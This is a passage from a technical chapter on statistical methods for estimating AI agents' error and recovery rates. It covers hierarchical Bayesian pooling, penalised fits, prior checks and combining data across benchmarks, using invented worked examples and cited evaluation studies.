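A run can only recover if it has gone wrong first, so an agent that seldom errs gives little information about how well it recovers. Take agent B again, and an invented agent C that passes, recovers and fails from error at the same rates as B but falls into error a tenth as often. On average, 85 runs of each would produce these data:

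| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Error onset rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pass probability | 67% | 95% |
| Errors | 113 | 16 |
| Steps in error | 283 | 40 |
| Recoveries | 85 | 12 |
| 95% interval for a recovery rate of 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.53 |

C is a much better agent, but its recovery rate is far less certain. If the analyst splits C's 12 recoveries among five task categories, there is nearly a one in three chance that at least one category has none, even if each recovery is equally likely to fall in any category.

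Running C more often would help, but only up to a point, because the extra recoveries would come from the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the limit for pass rates. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

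where $\rho$ is the agent's true chance of passing a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that $\rho$ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. One run of each of 89 tasks gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Five runs of each reduce it to 3.7, and no number of runs can get it below 3.2. Running 178 tasks once each also gives 3.7, with 178 runs instead of 445. Recovery rates differ between tasks too, so an evaluator who wants more recoveries should usually add tasks before repeating old ones.

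### When an agent has no recoveries

Suppose agent D spent 12 steps in error and never recovered. Dividing recoveries by steps gives a recovery rate $r$ of zero, but the regression models $\log r$, which is then minus infinity. The log-likelihood of D's data is $-12r$, which keeps rising as $r$ falls toward zero, so no finite coefficient maximises it. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood. According to *Adjusted score functions for monotone likelihood in the Cox regression model* (2020), it happens most often when one category of a covariate contains only censored times, as it does here for an agent with no recoveries.

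Software may return numbers anyway. The documentation of SAS, a commercial statistics package, includes an example with a covariate designed to cause the problem. The fitted coefficient is 17.04 with a standard error of 1,080, which gives a rate ratio of about 25 million and a p-value of 0.99. Someone who looked only at the p-value would conclude that the covariate had no effect.

D's data are good evidence against high recovery rates but weak evidence against low ones. At a rate of 0.25, the chance of no recoveries in 12 steps is $e^{-12\times0.25}$, or 5%, so a one-sided test at the 5% level barely excludes 0.25. At a rate of 0.10, the chance is 30%. Bootstrapping D's tasks doesn't help, because every resample also contains no recoveries, which gives an interval of zero width.

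An additive regression usually fails in this way only if a whole AI model, scaffold or task category has no recoveries. A regression with an interaction for every pair of AI model and scaffold fails if any pair has none. The choice of reference group also matters, because if D is the reference, the recovery ratio of every other agent is infinite.

### Partial pooling by hand

Partial pooling also uses other agents' recovery rates to estimate D's. Suppose that recovery rates vary among agents according to a gamma distribution with shape $a=2$ and rate $b=10$. The mean recovery rate is then $a/b=0.2$, and 95% of agents have rates between 0.02 and 0.56. This distribution is the prior, which describes what the analyst would believe about D's recovery rate before seeing D's runs. Its density is proportional to $r^{a-1}e^{-br}$.

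An agent with $R$ recoveries in $T$ steps in error has a likelihood proportional to $r^{R}e^{-rT}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$r^{a+R-1}\,e^{-(b+T)r},$$

which is another gamma distribution, with shape $a+R$ and rate $b+T$. This is the posterior, and its mean is

$$\frac{a+R}{b+T}=\frac{T}{b+T}\cdot\frac{R}{T}+\frac{b}{b+T}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the agent's own rate and the prior mean. The prior has the same effect as adding 10 steps in error with two recoveries. D's estimate is therefore $2/22=0.09$, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.25. Agent E recovered 30 times in 120 steps, so its own rate is 0.25 and its pooled estimate is $32/130=0.246$, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.34. D's estimate is almost halfway between its own rate and the prior mean because D has little data, while E's is very close to its own rate.

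If the agents' true rates vary as the prior assumes, pooling reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate from 0.129 to 0.095 for agents with 12 steps in error, but only from 0.041 to 0.039 for agents with 120.

Pooling improves the estimates on average across agents, but it makes some of them worse. An agent with a true recovery rate of 0.6 per step, observed for 12 steps, will have a pooled estimate of 0.42 on average. This matters for comparisons because the best agents often have the least recovery data. If agents that seldom err also recover unusually fast, pooling toward a common average will systematically understate their recovery rates.

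The calculation also works when a step has several possible outcomes, with a Dirichlet distribution in place of the gamma prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior for graded answers to benchmark questions. A Dirichlet prior worth 10 steps in error, divided into two recoveries, one failure and seven steps of staying in error, gives D the same recovery estimate of 0.09. It also keeps the probabilities of the outcomes from adding up to more than one. TraceToChain's smoothed counts correspond to a Dirichlet prior that doesn't depend on the other agents' data. A hierarchical model instead uses the data from all the agents to set both the average and how strongly each agent's estimate is pulled toward it.

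### The full model

An agent isn't simply one of a list, since it combines an AI model with a scaffold and attempts particular tasks. The full model therefore pools each of these separately. Let $y$ be the number of moves of type $m$ in $T$ steps at risk, for a given AI model version $v$, scaffold $h$, task category $k$ and task $j$:

$$y\sim\text{Poisson}(T\lambda_m),\qquad \ln\lambda_m=\alpha_m+u_{m,v}+w_{m,h}+g_{m,k}+t_{m,j}.$$

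The baseline $\alpha_m$ is the average log rate of the move. The other four terms are random effects, or departures from that average. The effects of scaffolds, categories and tasks come from normal distributions with mean zero, each with its own standard deviation. The task effect stands for whatever makes a task hard throughout, which survival analysts call a frailty. An analyst with data from several benchmarks can add a benchmark effect in the same way.

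Versions from one developer probably resemble each other, so they get an extra level:

$$u_{m,v}\sim N(d_{m,q},\,\sigma_m^2),\qquad d_{m,q}\sim N(0,\,\delta_m^2),$$

where $d_{m,q}$ is the effect of developer $q$. A new version with few recoveries is then drawn toward the same developer's other versions, and an estimate for a version with no runs at all is the developer's average. The extra level is useful only if some developers have several versions in the logs. The seven AI models in Zhao and colleagues' grid come from seven different developers, so those data can't separate the two levels and the analyst should drop one.

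The last part of the model is a correlation between each version's onset effect and its recovery effect. Every recovery follows an error onset, so there are always at least as many onsets as recoveries, though the margin can be small (C has 16 onsets and 12 recoveries). If versions that err less also tend to recover faster, the onsets provide extra evidence about recovery. For example, if both spreads are 0.5 and the correlation is $-0.6$, a version with half the average onset rate has an expected recovery rate about 1.5 times the average before its own recoveries are counted. This could partly correct the bias against the best agents.

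*Multilevel network meta-regression for multistate models* (Jansen, 2026) uses the same technique to combine cancer trials. Each patient is stable, has progressed or has died, and the treatment effects on all transitions between these states come from one multivariate normal distribution. If a trial has few deaths before progression, its results on progression can then help estimate the treatment effect on those deaths. However, the published code includes random effects only on the transition from stable to progressed.

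Data on agents will rarely be enough to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if the true effects of seven AI models were known exactly, an observed correlation of $-0.6$ would have a 95% interval from about $-0.9$ to 0.3. The estimated correlation would therefore depend mostly on its prior, so the recovery estimates are worth reporting with and without that prior.

The R package brms fits the model from the stacked table, with one row for each move:

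```r
brm(events ~ 0 + move + (0 + move | developer/version) +
      (0 + move || scaffold) + (0 + move || category) +
      (0 + move || task) + offset(log(steps)),
    family = poisson)
```

A single bar lets the effects on different moves correlate, and a double bar makes them independent. The package's default priors on the spreads are wide, so the analyst should set these priors explicitly.

### Priors and what they mean

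A prior on a spread is easier to judge after converting it into rate ratios. With a spread of $\sigma$ on the log scale, 95% of groups have rates within a factor of $e^{1.96\sigma}$ of the average. The spread also determines how strongly the model pools. A group with $n$ events has a log rate with variance $1/n$, so the weight on the group's own data is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1/n}=\frac{n}{n+1/\sigma^2}.$$

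Pooling is thus worth about $1/\sigma^2$ events, although the approximation is poor for groups with only one or two.

| Spread $\sigma$ | 95% of groups within a factor of | Events that pooling is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 1 |

The analyst can put a prior on the spread instead of fixing it at one value. A common choice is the half-normal, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it gives a 50% probability that the spread is below 0.34 and a 95% probability that it is below about 1. The model can still estimate large differences between groups if the data support them.

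The baselines need priors too. For recovery, a reasonable prior on $\alpha$ is a normal distribution centred on $\ln 0.2$ with a standard deviation of 0.7, which gives a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.79 per step for the average recovery rate. For error onset, a normal prior centred on $\ln 0.05$ with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.36. The usual default for the correlation is the LKJ prior with parameter 2. For two effects, it puts 95% of its weight between $-0.81$ and 0.81, so it makes only near-perfect correlations unlikely.

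The spread of effects within a group can't be estimated well when the group has only a few members. Even if the effects of three scaffolds were measured perfectly, the 95% interval for their spread would run from about half to more than six times the observed value. One solution is to fix the spread at 0.5 instead of estimating it. The scaffold terms are then ordinary regression coefficients, mildly shrunk toward zero.

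Another option is a tighter prior. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) gave a covariate with three levels of task difficulty a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which favors very small differences between the levels. They had 11,650 observations and separate task effects that could absorb most of the difference, but recovery data are too scarce for so strong a prior. Zhao and colleagues' collection has roughly 140 recoveries per scaffold. With that many, pooling would remove about 40% of a real difference between scaffolds if the spread were 0.1, and about 3% if it were 0.5.

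### Penalised and reduced-rank fits

A simpler remedy for a monotone likelihood is a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. Heinze and Schemper (2001), in *A solution to the problem of monotone likelihood in Cox regression*, adapted one that Firth had proposed in 1993 to reduce bias in small samples. SAS's *The SURVEYPHREG Procedure* gives the formula:

$$\ell^*(\beta)=\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\ln|I(\beta)|,$$

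where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood and $I$ the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves.

In the Poisson model for one agent, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a recovery to the observed count. The information about $\ln r$ is the expected number of recoveries, $rT$, so the penalty adds $\tfrac12\ln r$, plus a constant, to the log-likelihood. D's estimate becomes $0.5/12=0.042$ and E's becomes $30.5/120=0.254$.

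Heinze and Schemper found that intervals based on the shape of the penalised likelihood are often better than the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With D, for example, the usual interval, calculated on the log scale, runs from 0.003 to 0.67, but an agent that recovered at 0.67 per step would have only a 0.03% chance of making no recoveries in D's 12 steps. The interval from the penalised likelihood runs from 0.0003 to 0.28. Heinze and Ploner warn in *Package 'coxphf'*, their R package for the penalised Cox model, that the search for these limits may not converge, and suggest smaller search steps and up to 500 iterations.

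Firth's penalty needs no assumption about how agents vary, so it is a good choice for comparing two or three of them. But it uses no information from other agents, so D's estimate would be 0.042 whether the others recovered from nearly all their errors or hardly any.

*SMART-MC* (2024), a model of how multiple sclerosis patients switch between drugs, has a cruder rule for rare transitions. If a transition occurs fewer times than it has coefficients, the model drops its covariates and uses the observed proportion. Under this rule, an analyst fitting a recovery rate with 13 coefficients could estimate no differences between agents from 12 recoveries, and would estimate all of them very poorly with one more.

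Reduced-rank regression instead uses fewer coefficients by linking those of different moves. With $p$ covariates and $K$ moves, the coefficients form a $p\times K$ matrix $B$. *Reduced rank proportional hazards model for competing risks* (2005) requires $B=A\Gamma$, where, in this chapter's notation, $A$ is $p\times R$, $\Gamma$ is $R\times K$, and $R$ is smaller than both $p$ and $K$. One aim was to avoid imprecise estimates for rare moves. Fiocco, Putter and van Houwelingen later applied the idea to multi-state models in *Reduced-rank proportional hazards regression and simulation-based prediction for multi-state models* (2008), using bone-marrow transplant data. They got standard errors by repeatedly simulating patients' paths through the fitted model.

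The grid of seven AI models, three scaffolds and five task categories gives 12 covariates. With four moves, the full matrix has 48 coefficients. A rank-1 matrix has 15 free parameters and a rank-2 matrix has 28. At rank 1, each covariate has a single score, and each move multiplies that score by its own factor.

Rank 1 is a poor assumption for comparing recovery rates because it requires the agents' effects on onset and recovery to be in the same proportion. B errs twice as often as A and recovers three times as fast, but another agent might err half as often as A and also recover three times as fast. A rank 2 model can describe both agents, but it needs 13 more parameters. The function *redrank*, by Fiocco and Putter, in the R package mstate, also allows some covariates to keep a separate effect on every move, which would suit a scaffold that might change only recovery.

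Other software shrinks effects without reducing the rank. *Variable selection via fused sparse-group lasso penalized multi-state models incorporating molecular data* (2024) penalises a separate Cox regression for each transition. The penalties set some effects to exactly zero and make others equal across transitions, which is useful for choosing among many genes. For agents, an effect could be set to zero only because there were few recoveries, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that two agents recover equally fast. *The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis* (2022) describes an empirical Bayes alternative that estimates the parameters of the priors from the data instead of giving those parameters priors of their own. The package can measure time from entry into a state, which for a run in error is the number of steps since the error began.

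### What hierarchical models have shown in AI evaluation

No published study seems to have fitted a hierarchical model to the error and recovery rates of AI agents. The evidence so far comes from pass rates and from the success rates of attacks on language models.

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote software for hierarchical models of evaluation results and tried it on three cases, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated accuracies of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance fell midway between the two domains. The two overall figures differ partly because they define "overall" differently. An overall recovery rate requires the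 same choice of definition when one task category supplies most of the recoveries.

The case closest to agent logs was GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models about ten times per task, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, an AI model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. They compared a binomial regression, which gives each combination of covariates a single pass probability, with a beta-binomial one, which lets that probability vary further. The beta-binomial regression scored better on WAIC, which estimates predictive accuracy on new data. Both regressions already included task effects, so some of the variation must have come from particular AI models doing poorly on particular tasks.

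For transition rates, the equivalent step is to replace the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, in which each row's rate has a gamma distribution around the value predicted from the covariates. If recoveries are as uneven as GAIA passes, the Poisson version's intervals will be too narrow.

The GAIA case has no known right answer, so it can't show that the hierarchical estimates were more accurate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests the approach by comparing four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agentic benchmark. The hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agentic benchmark. As the amount of data varied, their estimates of the effect of reasoning changed about a quarter as much as those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of observations.

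That supports using hierarchical models when recoveries are scarce, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A model that ignored the data and always returned its prior would be perfectly stable. To show that pooled estimates are more accurate, a study would have to hide most of an agent's runs, estimate its rates from the rest, and compare the estimates with the rates in the hidden runs.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) did test predictions on held-out data. The paper studied prompts that try to make a language model misbehave, many of which are near copies of each other. Its statistical model groups prompts by meaning, treats the number of groups as unknown, and assumes that every prompt in a group has the same chance of success. On four sets of attacks against two language models, this grouping model reduced the average prediction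 error by 4% to 73%. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Grouping also changed a comparison between two language models. For one set of attacks, the raw success rates were 31% against Mamba-2.8B and 21% against Pythia-2.8B. With grouping, they were 26% and 24%. Hand-labelled groups reversed the order, with rates of 20% and 23%. The Bayesian model's 95% interval for Mamba was 24% to 28%, which excludes the 20% from the hand-labelled groups, so its intervals may be too narrow. Both language models are also small and old.

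A collection of similar tasks can give less information about recovery rates than its size suggests. If ten tasks share one broken package, an agent that knows the fix will recover in all ten, and those recoveries are little more evidence than a single one. An analyst could give each group of similar tasks its own random effect. Llewellyn and colleagues instead give each group an independent prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, so the estimate for one group doesn't use data from the others. For D, that prior would add one recovery and one step without recovery to the data, giving an estimate of $1/14=0.07$ regardless of how other agents did.

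Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two AI models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be risky for recovery rates, because scarce data produce wide intervals that can very easily contain narrower ones. For example, an agent with two recoveries in eight steps has a recovery rate interval of 0.06 to 0.49 under the gamma prior. Agent E's interval of 0.17 to 0.34 lies entirely inside it, so the rule would call the two agents equivalent, although one could recover several times as fast as the other.

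### Checking the fit

A hierarchical model is usually fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and another 2,000 to 4,000 for the estimates. They check that there are almost no divergences (steps where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down), that the chains give similar results (an $\hat R$ statistic close to 1.00), and that the effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would be equally informative) is large enough.

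Groups with few events tend to cause divergences, because their effects and the spread constrain each other tightly when the spread is small. The usual fix, called a non-centred parameterisation, is to write each effect as a mean plus the spread times a standard normal variable, $u=d+\sigma z$, and sample $z$ instead of $u$. This changes the sampling but not the model.

Passing these checks means only that the sampler has explored the posterior properly. A prior predictive check tests the priors by simulating rates from them before the model is fitted to any data. Priors that seem reasonable individually may not be reasonable together. The full model has five kinds of random effect, for developer, version, scaffold, category and task. With the recovery baseline given above and a half-normal prior of scale 1 on each spread, nearly a quarter of the simulated recovery rates exceed 1 per step.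 That share falls to about a tenth with a scale of 0.5 and about 4% with a scale of 0.25.

A chance can't exceed 1, so the analyst should either use the smaller scale for most of the effects or model the continuous-time rate $\lambda$. Under the rate model, the chance of an event in one step is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, which is always below 1.

Next, the analyst should simulate logs with known rates, using the actual numbers of agents, tasks and runs, and fit the model to them. Over many simulations, the 95% intervals should contain the true rates about 95% of the time. Zhu and Zhang generate training data for their neural network similarly, by drawing rates from the prior and simulating transitions. In Jansen's simulations, the estimates had negligible bias and the intervals had close to the right coverage, but only when the fitted model was correctly specified.

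It is therefore also worth simulating from processes that break the model's assumptions, such as one where the recovery rate falls as an error gets older, or one where agents that rarely err recover much faster than the rest. The second simulation would measure how far pooling understates the best agents' recovery rates for that set of logs.

A posterior predictive check simulates new logs from the fitted model and compares them with the real logs. Useful comparisons include the number of agent and category pairs with no recoveries, the variation in recoveries between tasks, and the longest recovery. A model with a constant recovery rate would almost never reproduce the 78-step recovery in Duan and colleagues' data. The check can also expose labelling faults. If a scoring rule makes recovery impossible for some kinds of task, as it did for Noorain and colleagues, pooling would give those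 tasks plausible recovery rates based on other tasks, and the simulated logs would contain recoveries that the real logs lack.

Finally, the analyst should change the priors and see which conclusions move. This table repeats the estimates for D and E under gamma priors that all have a mean of 0.2 but differ in strength:

| Prior worth | D: 0 recoveries in 12 steps | E: 30 recoveries in 120 steps |
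|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.059 | 0.248 |
| 10 steps | 0.091 | 0.246 |
| 20 steps | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 100 steps | 0.179 | 0.227 |

E's rate changes by less than 10%, while D's triples. Llewellyn and colleagues found that their results held up under a range of vague priors and changed only under strongly informative ones, but they ran each prompt 25 times. For an agent like D, an honest report gives the range of estimates under several defensible priors and the number of steps and recoveries behind them.

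## Pooling data from several benchmarks

Recoveries are scarce on most benchmarks, so an analyst may want to combine data from several. The analyst can fit each benchmark separately, pool the ratios between agents' rates, or pool the rates themselves. Pooling the ratios assumes that one agent's advantage over another is similar on every benchmark, but lets each benchmark have its own overall rate. Pooling the rates treats all the logs as one collection. Separate fits give the widest intervals and pooled rates the narrowest, but pooled rates can be badly wrong.

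### How adding up counts hides a difference

Give agents A and B new data for this example, from two invented benchmarks, X and Y:

| Benchmark | A, recoveries / steps in error | A's rate | B, recoveries / steps in error | B's rate | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 / 20 | 0.10 | 180 / 900 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Y | 180 / 900 | 0.20 | 8 / 20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Added together | 182 / 920 | 0.198 | 188 / 920 | 0.204 | 1.03 |

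Agent B recovers twice as fast as agent A on both benchmarks, X and Y, but the two look equal when their counts are summed. Both agents recover slowly on X and quickly on Y. Nearly all of B's steps in error were on X and nearly all of A's were on Y, so summing mostly compares B where recovery is slow with A where it is quick. This is Simpson's paradox. If B recovered 1.9 times as fast as A on each benchmark instead of twice as fast, A would look slightly faster in the summed counts.

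The interval for the summed data is also misleading, because with 370 recoveries it runs from 0.84 to 1.27 and excludes the true ratio. Fitting the benchmarks separately gives a ratio of 2.0 on each, with intervals of 0.5 to 8.1 on X and 0.98 to 4.1 on Y. Both intervals include 1, so neither benchmark alone shows a clear difference. A regression with a baseline for each benchmark and one shared ratio gives 2.0, with an interval of 1.06 to 3.8. This interval is much wider than the one for the summed data because it depends mainly on A's two recoveries on X and B's eight on Y.

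If each agent had spent 460 steps in error on each benchmark, the sums and the regression would both have given 2.0, and the regression's interval would have run from 1.6 to 2.5. But an evaluator can't fix the number of steps in error, because it depends on how often the agent errs and how long it takes to recover, so the imbalance can arise even when both agents attempt the same tasks.

### What the benchmarks have to agree on

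Pooling rates assumes that the benchmarks define steps, errors and recovery in the same way and that errors are equally hard to fix on each benchmark. The second assumption can fail even when one team labels all the runs. Duan and colleagues used one labelling scheme for desktop and web tasks and found that prolonged corrections were more common on the web tasks.

Pooling ratios requires less agreement between benchmarks than pooling rates. If benchmark X logs actions in pairs, the continuous-time rates of all agents double there, but their ratios stay the same. A looser definition of error can change the ratios. Suppose that two agents make blocking errors at 0.05 and 0.10 per step, and that one benchmark also counts harmless slips, which both agents make at 0.05 per step. The onset rates there are 0.10 and 0.15, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. It would stay at 2 only if the second agent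 also made twice as many slips as the first.

No baseline can correct for a benchmark that measures a different quantity. Woo and colleagues score the next action after a failed tool call. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on enterprise software, seems to count an error as recovered if the run goes on to pass. At the rates first given for A and B, B's recovery rate is 3.0 times A's, but its recovered share is only 1.5 times as high. Averaging a 3.0 from one benchmark with a 1.5 from another would give a number that describes neither quantity. The two quantities can also diverge in real data. On the tasks that all their models shared, Duan and colleagues found that the models recovered from different shares of their errors, yet each took a median of two steps to recover.

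Some sources can't contribute rates because they don't report exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that records of AI failures rarely include it. A benchmark that publishes recoveries but not the number of steps agents spent in error has the same problem. If one benchmark measures exposure in tool calls and another in hours, their rates are not comparable, but the ratios between agents' rates may be if a tool call takes each agent about the same time.

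The decision to pool can differ between error onset and recovery. Woo and colleagues note that a growing number of benchmarks make tools fail on purpose. The designers of these benchmarks decide how often those errors occur, so the onset ratios are weak evidence about the agents, but the recovery ratios may still be worth pooling.

### A baseline for each benchmark, and ratios from a common distribution

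Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials. In a network meta-analysis, each trial compares a few treatments, and treatments that appear in several trials link them together, much as shared models link scaffolds in a connected design. Jansen applies this to each transition of a multi-state model. With benchmarks in place of trials, agents in place of treatments, and rates that don't change over time, the model for move $m$ by agent $k$ on benchmark $b$ is

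$$\ln\lambda_{mbk}(x)=\mu_{mb}+\delta_{mbk}+x(\beta_m+\omega_{mk}),\qquad \delta_{mbk}\sim N(\gamma_{mk},\tau_m^2).$$

Each benchmark $b$ has its own baseline $\mu_{mb}$. $\delta_{mbk}$ is agent $k$'s log ratio to a reference agent on that benchmark, and $\gamma_{mk}$ is its average over benchmarks. The covariate $x$ is a feature of the task or error, $\beta_m$ is its effect on every agent, and $\omega_{mk}$ is any additional effect on agent $k$. Both $\delta$ and $\omega$ are zero for the reference agent.

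The spread $\tau$ sets how much the ratio can vary between benchmarks. At $\tau=0$ the ratio is the same on every benchmark, which gives the interval of 1.06 to 3.8 for X and Y. At $\tau=0.3$ the interval widens to 0.91 to 4.4, which includes equal rates. Even if the average ratio were known to be exactly 2, with $\tau=0.3$ the ratio on a new benchmark could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.6. Two benchmarks are too few to estimate $\tau$, so an analyst with only two should report the ratio for several values of $\tau$.

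Jansen gives every trial its own baseline and does not pool the baselines, which is safer when agents are unevenly spread over the benchmarks. Partial pooling with a tight prior on the spread of the baselines would bring those of X and Y closer together and move the estimated ratio back toward 1.03.

The covariate terms are useful when the ratios differ between benchmarks for a known reason. In *Agent-Diff*, giving agents the relevant documentation raised the recovered share by 21.3 percentage points for errors in call parameters and by 20.8 points for reasoning failures. For skipped subtasks, the recovered share was zero with or without documentation. A benchmark on which most errors are skipped subtasks would therefore show almost no benefit from documentation, even if documentation helped equally with the other errors on every benchmark. With error type as a covariate, the model requires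 only that the ratio for each type of error be the same across benchmarks.

This adjustment should use data on individual steps or errors. A trend across benchmarks, such as one between each benchmark's ratio and its average task length, may not hold for individual tasks, and a handful of benchmarks is too few to estimate it well.

Jansen's method can also include trials that publish only survival curves. It averages the patient-level model's predictions for each kind of patient over the trial's mix of patients, and matches the average to the published curve. In simulations with six trials, the standard error was 9% larger when only four trials had patient-level data than when all six did. It was 27% larger with two and 44% larger with one.

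Many agent benchmarks publish only pass rates, so a similar method would be attractive. It would predict each task's pass probability from the four rates, average these probabilities over the tasks, and match the average to the published pass rate. It would probably lose much more precision than the method in Jansen's simulations did, because a pass rate is a single number that depends on all four rates, whereas a survival curve shows how the risk changes over time.

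### What does not carry over from clinical trials

The separate baselines and the links through shared treatments carry over directly to agents, and so does the limitation that the network estimates ratios but not the absolute level in a new setting. To predict an agent's recovery rate on a new benchmark, an evaluator has to run at least one agent from the network on it or assume that it resembles an old benchmark.

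Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, which makes the groups comparable, but this randomisation does not carry over to agent benchmarks. Evaluators could make agents even more comparable by giving them all the same tasks, but public leaderboards often don't do this. Developers choose where to submit and often build a scaffold for one particular benchmark. Even agents given the same tasks don't necessarily have the same errors to recover from.

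Death means the same thing in every trial, but the meaning of an error varies between benchmarks. A drug is also nearly the same in two trials, whereas two leaderboards may use one agent name for different scaffold versions or reasoning settings. Pan and colleagues warn that changing the prompt, model or tools may invalidate evidence from an earlier configuration. Each version should therefore have its own ratio, with pooling between similar versions.

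In Jansen's model, patients never return from progressed disease to the stable state, but agents do recover from errors. This matters for benchmarks without logs, because the formulas that connect the rates to the published curves assume that nobody returns. With complete logs it is not a problem, because each transition has its own regression. Jansen's rates also depend on the time since a patient entered the trial, whereas an agent's recovery rate probably depends more on the time since the error. Changing the time scale is routine with individual records but harder with only the published curves.

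Pooling also does not remove bias from unrecorded differences between patients or tasks. Jansen simulated patients with an unrecorded trait (a frailty) that raised all their rates. A true rate ratio of 0.50 was estimated at about 0.55, and the 95% intervals for the ratios adjusted to a target population contained the true value only 88% of the time. Using patient-level records from all six trials lowered coverage to 80%, because the intervals became narrower around a biased estimate. An analyst who pools several benchmarks without allowing for task difficulty could make the same mistake.

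### How far differences between models transfer

No published study seems to have measured how well ratios of error or recovery rates transfer between benchmarks. The closest evidence concerns pass rates. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that evaluates agents on nine benchmarks, from web browsing to competitive programming. The data cover 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model). Nine models appear on every benchmark. One scaffold appears on eight benchmarks, another on two, and the other 11 on one each.

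The fitted model is a hierarchical logistic regression in which the log-odds of a pass are the sum of random effects for the benchmark, task, model and scaffold, and for their interactions. The table gives the size of each effect.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation, log-odds | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.41 | 32.8% |
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 25.8% |
| Task and scaffold | 1.03 | 5.2% |
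| Model | 0.78 | 3.3% |
| Benchmark and scaffold | 0.69 | 2.6% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 2.0% |
| Benchmark and model | 0.52 | 2.0% |
| Benchmark, model and scaffold | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Model and scaffold | 0.36 | 0.8% |
| Task and model | 0.88 | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 1.81 | 23.7% |

The standard deviations come from the main Bayesian fit. Hardy and colleagues estimated the shares with a faster method, averaging over many refits that each left out one combination of benchmark and scaffold. The columns differ most for the interaction between task and model, where the standard deviation of 0.88 implies about 4% of the variance but the reported share is 0.3%.

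Benchmark and task together account for 59% of the variance, and the model for about 3%. If benchmark coverage is uneven across models, pooled pass rates would therefore mostly reflect which benchmarks each model attempted. This is strong evidence against pooling absolute pass rates.

Whether ratios transfer depends on how large the lasting differences between models are relative to the differences specific to one benchmark. For models under the same scaffold, the lasting variance is the sum of the model and model-scaffold variances, $0.78^2+0.36^2=0.74$. The benchmark-specific variance is $0.52^2+0.55^2=0.57$. The correlation between a model's standing on two benchmarks would then be about $0.74/(0.74+0.57)=0.56$, even with unlimited tasks. If the two benchmarks use different scaffolds, it falls to about 0.46. These figures are rough, because the 95% interval for the benchmark-model standard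 deviation runs from 0.12 to 0.80.

For two models under one scaffold, the benchmark-specific part of the log odds ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.07, so the odds ratio on one benchmark often differs from the average by a factor of nearly 3. If ratios of recovery rates varied that much, pooling X and Y would add very little.

The raw rankings agree even less. Hardy and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, for all 36 pairs of benchmarks. The average is 0.22, so two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on two benchmarks only about 61% of the time. Four values are negative. Some of this disagreement is noise, since one benchmark has only 33 tasks and two have 50.

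These results still support pooling ratios over relying on one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues measure reliability as the share of variation in models' measured standing that reflects lasting differences between them. Adding unlimited similar tasks to a single benchmark would raise reliability by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raises it from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages that models have on only one benchmark partly average out. They project that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for running all the tasks.

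The pooled results depend heavily on one benchmark. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, increased the uncertainty more than leaving out any other, and Hardy and colleagues traced most of the increase to a scaffold that appears only in that benchmark. Their estimates are also specific to the models they studied. If those models had been more alike, lasting differences between them would have accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

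The study can't show which transition rates fail to transfer, because a pass rate combines all of them. An advantage specific to one benchmark could come from passing sooner, making fewer errors or recovering from more of them. Recovery ratios might transfer better than pass rates if recovery depends on a general skill such as reading error messages, or worse if it depends on knowing particular tools.

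### Testing the pooling on a held-out benchmark

An analyst can test the pooling by leaving out one benchmark, fitting the model to the others, and predicting the ratios on the one left out. The level of the held-out benchmark is unknown, but the test doesn't need it. Given the total number of recoveries there, the expected share that belongs to agent $k$ is

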